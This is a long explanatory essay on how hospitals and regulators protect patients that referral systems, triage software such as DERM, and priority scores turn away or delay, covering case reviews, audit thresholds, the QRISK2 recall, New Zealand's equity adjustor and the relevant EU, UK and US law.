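A GP who thinks a hospital has given a patient too low a priority can send a new referral or ask for a review. This can prevent harm, but only if a clinician reads the request. The Health and Disability Commissioner's *Waitemata District Health Board Referrals* describes two cases from Waitematā in Auckland that show how this can fail.

In 2013 a man with a history of skin cancer had a growth under his eyebrow. The hospital graded his referral as urgent but sent him the same letter as every other accepted patient, which mentioned an appointment within five months. In August his GP asked for a priority review because the growth was larger and more painful. Office staff acknowledged the request but never logged it, and no clinician graded it. The man saw a specialist in late September, almost five months after the referral. Surgeons later removed a squamous cell carcinoma,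 along with his eye and part of his skull.

In 2014 another GP twice requested higher priority for a man with a swelling in his neck. Staff printed both requests, but there is no evidence that a clinician received either. Four days before his appointment, the man went to the emergency department, and doctors then diagnosed thyroid cancer. The health board accepted that it should have raised his priority.

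The hospital had accepted both men, so their care was delayed, not refused. But the same office handled referrals for patients the hospital might decline. Its acknowledgements confirmed only that it had received the GPs' requests. A safer system would notify the GP when a clinician has graded the request, and alert a manager if nobody has graded it within a few days.

### Martha's Rule

Under Martha's Rule, patients, relatives and staff in English hospitals can request a rapid review by a clinician from outside the treating team if they think a patient is deteriorating and the team is not responding. The rule is named after Martha Mills, who developed sepsis in hospital and died in 2021, aged 13. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care promptly. Under the rule, staff also ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they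 are getting better or worse.

The law firm guide *Martha's Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (Penningtons Manches Cooper, 2026) gives the latest totals. Hospitals recorded 19,177 calls between September 2024 and July 2026. Of these, 5,660 concerned acute deterioration and 749 led to a transfer, for example to intensive care.

NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives a fuller breakdown of the first 13,481 calls. Of these, 4,336 concerned acute deterioration and led to 574 transfers to intensive or more specialised care and 1,930 other changes in treatment, so at least 19% of all calls changed a patient's care. It is unclear how many of those changes prevented serious harm.

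Most calls (72%) came through the route for families and carers. Staff made far fewer, but 61% of their calls up to February 2026 helped identify acute deterioration, about twice the share for all calls. Staff can see test results and know what deterioration looks like, whereas families may call about other problems with care.

LBC's *Martha’s Rule to be extended to every hospital A&E department in England* reports that the scheme will reach all emergency departments by March 2028. It would then cover patients who get worse in the waiting room after a nurse or triage software has rated them as less urgent. In an eight-month pilot at seven trusts, people made 69 calls, just over one per trust each month. Some of the patients later had urgent surgery or moved to intensive care.

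Martha's Rule does not cover declined referrals. The law firm stresses that the rule isn't a general second-opinion service and gives patients no right to a particular test or treatment. A woman at home whose referral was returned with advice can't use the rule to demand an appointment. She can return to her GP or, if she suddenly gets worse, go to the emergency department.

### Active review in New Zealand

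A hospital can also set a date for reassessing patients it has turned away, so that they don't have to ask. New Zealand called this active review, which the Office of the Auditor-General described in a 2011 report. It was for patients who had seen a specialist and needed an operation but had scored just below the hospital's threshold, if there was a realistic chance that they would soon get bad enough to reach it. The hospital reassessed them every six months and scheduled the operation if they qualified. If they were still below the threshold after two years, it returned them to their GP.

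Active review can catch a deteriorating patient before serious harm occurs if the interval between reviews suits the disease. Six months may be acceptable for an arthritic hip but is too long for a possible melanoma.

The method also depends on the threshold staying the same. Suppose a woman scores 57 when the threshold is 60. Six months later she is worse and scores 62, but the hospital has lost a surgeon and raised the threshold to 65. She is still below the threshold, although her new score would have qualified her at her first assessment. A fairer rule would compare her new score with the threshold that applied when she joined the review list.

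The 2011 process had no equivalent for patients whose referrals the hospital declined before a specialist saw them. These patients had to rely on their GP to refer them again.

### Looking for a fault across many patients

Individual safeguards can miss a fault that affects many patients slightly. Linking discharge records to later cancer diagnoses can expose it, though often after months or years. A hospital can find some missed cases sooner by searching its own records for patients who return with the same lesion. Edge Health lists this search as a job for "the deployment site or manufacturer". The contract should name one of them, because each could otherwise leave the search to the other.

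Software can become less accurate after an update or when the mix of patients changes. It can also fail when staff misuse it, for instance by photographing lesions it is not meant to assess. Edge Health therefore recommends breaking down the results by lesion position, skin type and age, and monitoring how each clinic applies the exclusion rules.

An overall figure can hide a failure at one site. Suppose ten hospitals each clear the same number of lesions, and 0.2% of those cleared at each hospital are melanomas. If a faulty camera raises the rate at one hospital to 1%, the overall rate rises only to 0.28%. A sudden jump in the share of lesions the software clears at that hospital would be a quicker warning, because staff can see it the same day without waiting for biopsies.

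Some mistakes have nothing to do with the software's accuracy. At one service, dermatologists check that the patient's identity and the lesion's position match the hospital's records in every benign case. Without that check, a patient could be given the all-clear based on another patient's mole.

A hospital that finds a missed patient can report the case through the Yellow Card scheme run by the MHRA, the UK's medical device regulator. Manufacturers must report adverse incidents to the MHRA. One report won't show how common a fault is, but reports from several hospitals may show a pattern that none of them could see alone.

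### A limit that stops automatic discharge

The hospital also has to decide in advance how many missed patients will make it stop automatic discharges. Otherwise, managers will have to decide while the clinics are full and the software is reducing the number of appointments needed.

As a starting point, Edge Health suggests that software should have a negative predictive value of at least 99% for melanoma, because dermatologists had 98.9% in two studies. DERM had 99.8%. Hospitals would regularly take 660 lesions that the software had cleared, perhaps every four months at first, and review them as if it had flagged them. If the result fell below the standard, they could re-examine past discharges, audit more often or temporarily restore a second read for everyone.

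But the 99% limit is easy to meet, because only 2.5% of the lesions in Edge Health's data were melanomas. A hospital that discharged everyone unseen would have a negative predictive value of 97.5%. DERM labelled 59 of the 835 melanomas as something else, and 19 of those still went to a dermatologist because DERM flagged another possible serious condition. DERM would have to mislabel about 270 melanomas, nearly a third of them, for the negative predictive value to fall to 99%.

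Edge Health also simulated how long audits of 660 lesions would take to detect a fall from 99.8%.

| Time between audits | Fall to 98% | Fall to 97% | Fall to 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 109 days | 48 days | 45 days |
| 4 months | 174 days | 74 days | 64 days |
| 6 months | 280 days | 152 days | 122 days |

The last two columns describe software that does worse than sending everyone home, which is unlikely unless melanoma becomes more common. Even a fall to 98% would mean mislabelling about two-thirds of melanomas. The most frequent audits would take three and a half months on average to detect a fault that serious, and waiting for biopsy results could add to the delay.

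The audits would be slow because the simulation raises an alarm only when the result is significantly below 99%. By a standard binomial calculation, that takes 13 missed melanomas among 660 lesions. A hospital could instead test whether the software is doing worse than its usual 99.8%, which would require only five misses to raise an alarm. An audit using that rule would have about a 79% chance of detecting a fall to 99%, and only about one audit in 90 would raise a false alarm.

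A clear stopping rule would therefore be to suspend automatic discharge as soon as an audit finds a fifth missed melanoma, even if the sample is unfinished. This protects patients not yet assessed, but those already discharged need a separate review. Suspending discharge also requires spare staff for second reads. A hospital that has given its dermatologists other work may be unable to restore these reads at short notice, so the plan should specify who will do them.

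### Recalling patients after the QRISK2 error

When a fault has already affected many patients, the remaining option is to recall everyone whose score may have been wrong. GP practices in England had to do this in 2016 because of an error in the version of QRISK2 built into SystmOne, a records system made by TPP. QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years, which helps GPs decide whom to offer statins. According to Pulse, 2,500 practices used SystmOne.

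The QRisk2 calculator could fill in its fields automatically from the patient's record, but it translated some of the record's codes wrongly. The MHRA (2016) said the resulting scores could be too high or too low, but considered the overall risk to patients low. Scores were correct if the GP cleared the fields and typed in the information by hand. The fault may have affected scores since 2009. Digital Health (2016) put the number of patients affected at up to 270,000.

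TPP identified the problem in April 2016. Late that month it sent GPs lists of affected patients, but these went back only to October 2015. It disabled the calculator in May. Pulse reported that the MHRA would investigate whether the calculator should have stayed in use so long after the first signs of a problem.

TPP corrected the calculator in June and then recalculated the scores. In *In full*, a letter from NHS England to the affected practices, David Geddes explained that the average change was fairly small. The main danger was for patients whose new score crossed a treatment threshold, and the letter set out an order for reviewing them.

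| Priority | Patients | Original score | Recalculated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not taking statins | Below 20% | 20% or higher |
| 2 | Not taking statins | Below 10% | 10% to 20% |
| 3 | Taking statins | 10% or higher | Below 10% |
| 4 | High blood pressure, not taking medication for it | Below 20% | 20% or higher |

The first group also included patients who had a low original score but a medical condition that was itself a reason to take statins. Some patients had moved to practices that used other software, so a national NHS data body traced them and sent both scores to their new GPs.

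The new scores could not show exactly which patients the error had affected. They used each patient's latest information, so a score might have risen simply because the patient had aged. In the third group, statins had lowered patients' cholesterol, so GPs could not tell what the score would have been without treatment.

The recall was possible because practices still had the original scores and enough information to recalculate them. To do the same, a skin clinic would need to keep each photograph, the software's result and the software version that produced it. It could then run a corrected version on the old photographs and call patients back, starting with those whose label had changed from benign to melanoma. At one of the services Edge Health interviewed, the software was not fully linked to the hospital's records, which would make such a recall harder.

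Recalling patients is even harder under a ranking rule. The American transplant network could restore kidney patients' lost waiting time, but a hospital can't retroactively provide an intensive care bed that a patient needed last month.

The QRISK2 recall was also slow. According to NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017), a programme to pay practices for the reviews began in February 2017, ten months after TPP found the error. Practices that signed up received £6.50 per affected patient, funded by TPP. They had until the end of May to review the records and until the end of October to start any treatment needed. Some patients had been reviewed earlier, but others could have waited 18 months after TPP found the error before starting treatment. Practices had to report how many patients they had reviewed and how many needed a consultation, but not how many had already had a heart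 attack or stroke.

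## Ethical and legal duties to patients turned away

A hospital that recalls patients after an error is repairing harm it has already done, but it must also justify having put them at risk. People who accept the same figures on missed cancers can still disagree about whether the risk was justified, because they disagree about who should bear it and what the hospital owes those who do.

### The case for letting software decide

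Defenders of automatic routing point to patients who aren't seen in time and to inconsistency among clinicians, such as the Waitematā cardiologists, who declined referrals at widely different rates. Specialists are scarce, so the time they spend on harmless moles is taken from sicker patients. If software clears healthy people about as safely as clinicians do, a hospital that insists on checking every case harms waiting patients for little benefit.

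The point about inconsistency is the weakest part of this argument. Software gives the same photograph the same label every time, so it also repeats its mistakes. If one dermatologist in ten would dismiss a pale melanoma, a patient who asks a second one will probably get a better answer, but resubmitting the same photograph to software that dismissed it won't help.

The argument from scarcity depends on who gets the time saved. If the skin clinic in the example of 10,000 referrals drops its second read, it saves about 660 hours of reading, and another 600 hours of appointments for the patients whom the readers would have brought back. That is enough for 3,780 appointments of 20 minutes. If these all go to other urgent referrals, the clinic will see about 227 people with cancer sooner. But it will also send home 18 people whose cancers a second reader would have caught. If they take 16 months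 to come back, the average in Edge Health's small group of returning patients, their delays will total 288 months. If every month of delay counts equally, the clinic would have to see each of the 227 more than five weeks sooner to make up for this, and few people on a 28-day pathway can gain that much.

The specialist time saved by automatic discharge could do more good in the routine queue, where patients wait much longer and some may have an undetected cancer. A hospital that defends automatic discharge for this reason should be able to show that its routine waits have fallen.

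### The case against

Opponents reply that the risk is unfairly distributed, because the 30 people with cancer whom the software clears bear the harm while others benefit from the saving. No clinician looked at their photographs. If one of them complains, the hospital can blame the software, whose maker can in turn blame the hospital's photographs.

Although the freed capacity goes to others, most of the people sent home also benefit, because they get a quick answer and avoid an unneeded appointment. Before the assessment, nobody knows who the 30 will be. Everyone referred runs a small risk and stands to benefit from a shorter queue, much as everyone vaccinated runs a small risk of a serious side effect. This arrangement is fair only if the risk is spread roughly evenly. It is worse for people with dark skin if the software misses more of their cancers, and for isolated or disabled people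 who would struggle to come back.

The complaint that nobody examined the case is partly about accuracy. A dermatologist who spends a minute on a photograph may do no better than the software. But a clinician can act on information the software cannot use, as the Swedish radiologists did when they recalled women who had reported a lump.

The complaint is also about respect, because someone who has to live with a decision about a possible cancer may reasonably want it to be made by a person who is accountable for it and can make an exception. A right to ask for a clinician's review afterwards meets much of this objection. If 5% of the 3,978 cleared patients used it, the reviews would take about 33 hours at 10 minutes each, compared with about 660 hours for a second read of all the cleared patients. However, the patients who ask may not be the ones with cancer.

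Responsibility is hard to assign mainly because negligence law requires proof of fault. A hospital still owes patients a duty of care when it buys software. But a patient who sues in England must show that the hospital failed to take reasonable care, and a hospital that followed NICE's conditions may have acted reasonably even though the software missed a melanoma. In the European Union, a revised product liability directive covers software sold from 9 December 2026 and lets injured people claim from the maker without proving fault. They must still prove that the product was defective, and one missed cancer may not be enough if the maker had disclosed that its software misses one in twenty.

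### Making the risk fair

At a minimum, a hospital owes the patients it sends home evidence that they are no worse off than they would have been under the triage the software replaced. That evidence has to cover the highest-risk groups as well as the average patient.

Patients turned away also have a claim on part of the time saved. Sending 3,978 people home saves the clinic about 1,326 hours of face-to-face appointments. Examining a random 5% of them to find out whom the software misses would use 66 of those hours. A hospital that says it has no time for this check is keeping all the benefit while its patients bear the risk.

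Compensation without proof of fault would help patients who are harmed despite all the safeguards. New Zealand compensates people this way for treatment injuries, which can include those caused by a failure to diagnose or treat. But its Accident Compensation Act excludes injuries due solely to a decision about allocating resources. A patient may therefore get compensation if a doctor overlooked their cancer, but nothing if the hospital declined to see them because the clinic was full.

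### Consent when refusing means waiting

NICE says patients must give informed consent before a hospital uses AI in their care. Its committee heard that patients need enough information about how the AI compares with a dermatologist's assessment, in waiting times and accuracy, to accept or decline. Some will need extra help to understand this information. A hospital that has never checked the patients its AI cleared hasn't measured the risk of being wrongly cleared, so it can't properly inform new patients about that risk.

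Even a well-informed patient may feel unable to refuse triage by software. At two hospital sites, 86% of patients agreed to let the software decide, but some may have agreed because the alternative was slower.

A useful test of whether patients can freely refuse the software is to compare their wait if they refuse with the wait they would have had if the hospital had never bought it. Suppose people used to wait four weeks for a dermatologist. If the software now gives a result the same day and those who refuse it wait three weeks, the choice is real, because refusing leaves them no worse off than before. But if the hospital has closed clinics because it expects the software to do the work, and people who refuse now wait ten weeks, it is penalizing them for refusing. A hospital can guard against this by publishing the wait for patients who refuse and keeping it no longer than before.

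The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats consent similarly. Its recitals, which explain how to read its rules, state that consent is not free if a person cannot refuse "without detriment", and is unlikely to be free where there is a clear imbalance of power, especially if the organisation asking is a public authority. A public hospital that is a patient's only route to a cancer diagnosis fits that description well.

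Hospitals tend to offer assessment and discharge by software together, but they could also let patients consent to each separately. A form with one box for "the software may assess my photograph" and another for "the software may discharge me" would let patients accept the first and refuse the second.

Consent does not protect patients under a ranking rule, because a patient who needs an intensive care bed cannot opt out of being compared with the others who need one. A patient who thinks the score is wrong has to challenge it instead.

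### What a patient needs to contest a score

A letter that says only that a referral "did not meet the threshold" gives the patient nothing to dispute. If a woman fainted on the stairs but her GP mentioned only her breathlessness, a letter listing the facts behind her routine grade would let her see that the faint was missing. She would also need to know whom to tell, how soon that person must reply, and whether a clinician can change the grade.

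A patient turned away under a threshold rule needs to know her score, the cut-off, and roughly which facts would have moved her across it. If the system ranks patients instead, she also needs to know where the cut-off stood that week. In a dispute like the one over Rebeca Molina's score, which her family says staff could not raise, the most useful document would be a dated list of the information the system had about her.

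Explanations help patients less when the decision is based on a photograph. A man whose mole the software has labelled benign can check that the picture shows the right mole, but he can't challenge the classification himself. Having a dermatologist re-examine the mole would help him more than any explanation of how the software works.

None of the Black patients whom the American cost score underrated could have discovered this from their own number, because the fault appeared only when researchers compared thousands of people. A right to an explanation can therefore help a patient correct wrong facts about themselves, but an auditor has to check whether the score is fair to a group.

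### New Zealand's dispute over ethnicity

New Zealand's hospitals found it hard to defend a priority score in public without evidence for the number of points it assigns. Two health regions added an "equity adjustor" to their waiting lists that gave Māori and Pacific patients extra priority. Health New Zealand's *Evaluation of two tools used for waitlist prioritisation for planned care* (2024), by an independently chaired panel, describes both versions.

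A surgeon first decided that a patient needed an operation and graded its urgency. Software then reordered the list staff used when calling patients to schedule surgery, though clinicians could override the order. Auckland began using its version for all planned operations in October 2022 and extended it to first specialist appointments in June 2023. By October 2023, about 60,000 people were waiting for one.

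The version in the Southern district was a short sum:

score = 0.4 × (days waited ÷ target days) + 0.3 × deprivation decile + up to 2 points for recent emergency visits or a rural address + 1 point for Māori and Pacific patients

The deprivation decile ranks neighbourhoods from 1 (least deprived) to 10 (most deprived), and the target wait for a routine operation was 112 days. Suppose two people from decile 5 neighbourhoods in a city need routine operations, and neither has been to an emergency department recently. A Māori man who joins the list today scores 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. A woman of European descent reaches 2.5 only after waiting 280 days. But if she lived in a decile 9 neighbourhood, she would start at 2.7, ahead of him.

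In Auckland, ethnicity affected a patient's priority score much more than neighbourhood deprivation, which made little difference over a year. Among less urgent general surgery patients, for example, points began to build up faster after 90 days for Māori and Pacific patients and after 110 days for everyone else.

### The evidence of unequal access

The panel found inequalities at almost every stage of care. GPs are less likely to refer Māori patients to a specialist, and the Māori patients they do refer are more likely to wait over three months. Māori and Pacific patients assessed for cataract surgery are younger than European patients and have worse sight. Māori are about 66% less likely than Europeans to get a liver transplant, after adjustment for factors such as other illnesses. Differences in income and housing explain only part of the gap between Māori and other New Zealanders, so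 points for deprivation alone would not have closed it.

The evidence is more mixed for the wait between the surgeon's decision to operate and the operation, which is the stage where the adjustor was used. By June 2022, the number of people waiting over a year for surgery had risen by 53% among Māori and 49% overall, but by only 20% among Pacific patients. Reordering the surgical waiting list also did not help people whose GP never referred them.

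### The objections

The NZ Herald reported that some surgeons, speaking anonymously, called the equity adjustor policy medically indefensible. In the Royal Australasian College of Surgeons' *Equity adjustor tool a step in the right direction*, a representative of Māori surgeons replied that clinical priority would always come first.

The points did not guarantee that more urgent patients would be seen first, although that was the intention. In Auckland's urology service, a Māori patient in a less urgent category could overtake a European patient in the most urgent one if both had been waiting for about five months. Staff had usually booked the urgent patient long before then, and they looked for such cases by hand.

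The Southern sum allowed a bigger reversal of clinical priority. After 28 days, a routine Māori patient from a decile 10 neighbourhood would score 4.1, and an urgent European patient from a decile 1 neighbourhood would score 0.7. The panel's claim that a less urgent patient could never overtake a more urgent one who had waited as long is true only if the two are alike in every other respect. The flaw didn't matter much because staff mostly used the tool to choose among routine patients.

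A deeper objection is that the tool used facts about a group to make decisions about individuals. Cumming and Tenbensel identify this as a significant technical and ethical problem. A Māori patient who had reached the surgeon quickly got the same point as one who had struggled for years to get a referral, while an Indian or Chinese patient who had struggled just as long got none.

The alternative is to compensate each patient for a delay that their own records prove. The American transplant network did this for Black kidney patients, but most of them got nothing, often because old records were missing. Giving everyone in the group a point helps patients who can't prove they were delayed, but it also helps some who weren't. Which mistake is worse depends on how common delays missing from the records are, and New Zealand's hospitals had not measured this.

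In June 2023, officials told the Northern Advocate that the policy "is not being rolled out in Northland". But according to the evaluation, urology and orthopaedic departments there had been using the tool since April.

### What the evaluation found, and the outcome

The panel concluded that adjusting a waiting list for ethnicity was legally and ethically justifiable. New Zealand's Bill of Rights Act allows measures taken in good faith to help groups disadvantaged by discrimination, provided the measures are rational and proportionate to the disadvantage. The Pae Ora (Healthy Futures) Act 2022 also requires the health service to work towards equal outcomes, particularly for Māori.

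The specific point values were much harder to justify. Staff had chosen them by judgement and discussion, without calculating how much longer Māori and Pacific patients waited, so nobody could show that a head start of 280 days was proportionate. In the Northern region, the staff whom the panel interviewed could not fully explain how their tool worked or what was in it, so a patient would have had little chance of contesting a score.

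The panel could not tell whether either tool had worked, because the hospitals had introduced other measures at the same time and had not planned an evaluation. Supporters often cited a chart in which waiting times had evened out across ethnic groups. The chart covered the least urgent category in Auckland, which had only 35 people in July 2022. The panel also found no evidence of harm, but this is only mildly reassuring because hospitals did not routinely record harm to people on waiting lists.

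It recommended that hospitals keep using the tools for the time being while improving them. Health New Zealand accepted every recommendation except that one. It announced that Auckland would return to its earlier system, that the other districts had already stopped using the tools, and that it would reconsider how to prioritise waiting lists. Shane Reti, by then health minister, supported the decision, RNZ's *Health NZ drops equity adjustor tool* (2024) reported. In opposition, he had criticised the tool while acknowledging the inequalities, according to Hawke's Bay Today.

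Stopping the adjustor was defensible because its points were arbitrary. But the hospitals went back to the scores it had replaced, which nobody had tested in the same way and for which Health New Zealand had never demanded the same evidence. Cumming and Tenbensel found no data on how those scores had affected different groups in 25 years of use, and examining the scores was outside the panel's remit.

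The same argument arose in 2026 over diabetes drugs. Pharmac, the agency that decides which drugs New Zealand pays for, lets Māori and Pacific people with type 2 diabetes get certain drugs without proving a high risk of heart or kidney disease. It proposed to end this and to lower the required five-year risk of heart disease for everyone from 15% to 10%. According to Te Ao Māori News' *Diabetes medicine proposal slammed after Seymour confirms no modelling of Māori complications* (2026), Pharmac estimated that more than 23,000 extra people could become eligible over five years, but that up to 7,000 fewer Māori and Pacific people would.

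Patients have to see a doctor and have tests to get a risk score. Pharmac's own advisers warned that this could create barriers for some Māori and Pacific people, even though a score looks like a fairer test of need than ethnicity. Nobody had modelled the effect on diabetic complications among Māori.

### What the law gives a patient in late 2026

None of the laws below gives a patient the right to see a specialist. At most, they let the patient find out how the hospital reached its decision or ask a person to reconsider it.

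| Law | Human review for the patient | Explanation for the patient | Can a nominal human check avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if software alone decided | Yes | Possibly, but not if the clinician merely follows the score |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Yes, if software alone decided | Yes | Possibly, but the involvement must be "meaningful" |
| EU AI Act, emergency triage | No, only general oversight of the system | Yes | No |
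| EU AI Act, medical devices | No, only general oversight of the system | No | No |
| US rule, 45 CFR 92.210 | No | No | No |

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. European regulators' guidance gives access to health services as an example of such an effect. The article's exceptions are narrower for health data. A hospital needs either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards in both cases. A patient who consented can still ask for a person to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. If the hospital relies on a law, that law must set out the safeguards.

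Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a hospital could try to avoid it by having a clinician click "confirm" on every discharge. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman credit, and she wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have owed her the protection of Article 22.

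The ruling concerned loans, so applying it to hospitals is an inference, but its reasoning applies well there. The software's label is arguably the decision if a clinician confirms almost every label it proposes, but clearly isn't if second readers overturn 40% of proposed discharges, as they did with DERM. The same pathway could therefore fall inside or outside Article 22 depending on how its reviewers behave. Because of automation bias, reviewers may defer to the software while sincerely believing that they are making the decision themselves.

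Another article of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the court held that this requires an intelligible explanation of which personal data the system used and how, and that providing a formula is not enough. The woman whose faint was missing from her record could use this right to discover the omission.

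### The UK's 2025 changes

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. For most personal data, the Act lets organisations make significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards. It kept the stricter rule for health data, so an NHS hospital that lets software discharge patients still needs either their explicit consent or both legal authority and a substantial public interest.

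Whatever the basis for the decision, the hospital must tell patients about it and let them make their case, get a person to intervene, and contest the result. For patients DERM has discharged, this is the closest thing in British data law to a right to a review, but it is of little use unless the discharge letter mentions it.

The Act counts a decision as automated if it involved "no meaningful human involvement". This wording is clearer than "solely". A clinician who approves a hundred discharges without opening the photographs would probably not count as meaningfully involved. But ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, and patients can't easily find out how long the reviewer spent on their case. Hospitals could settle most doubts by publishing how often reviewers overturn the software and how much time they spend on each case.

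### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act puts duties on the companies that make high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them. Its list of high-risk uses includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is also high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale, as is required for most software that helps diagnose disease.

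The EU has postponed both sets of duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency triage and on 2 August 2028 for medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would not apply to them directly.

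Once the duties apply, makers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, override them and stay alert to automation bias. This protects patients only indirectly, because it doesn't entitle them to have a clinician review their case.

The Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. This right applies even if a clinician made the final decision, so a nominal human check does not remove it. But it covers only the uses listed in the Act. A patient whom software sends to the back of an emergency department's queue could ask for an explanation, probably from December 2027, but a patient whose mole was cleared by a medical device could not ask for one under this Act.

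Software that grades ordinary referrals is a borderline case. The list also includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential services, including healthcare, and lawyers could argue about whether grading a referral letter counts as assessing eligibility. A maker can have its system exempted by showing that it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and scoring a patient's health from their records is a form of profiling.

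### The American rule on discrimination

In the United States, the regulation 45 CFR 92.210 forbids healthcare providers that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools" on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. It covers paper scores as well as software, and it still applies when a tool only advises a clinician who makes the final decision. Since May 2025, providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

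Under this rule, patients get no review or explanation, but they can complain to the federal health department's Office for Civil Rights. This protection is indirect and useless to patients who don't know a score was involved.

The duty to look for risky tools also has a large gap. It would cover a kidney formula with a term for race, but not the cost score that underrated Black patients' needs, because that score did not use race. The general ban still applies to such a score, though proving a breach would require the kind of data that Obermeyer and colleagues had. Enforcement has also become less likely since an April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage.
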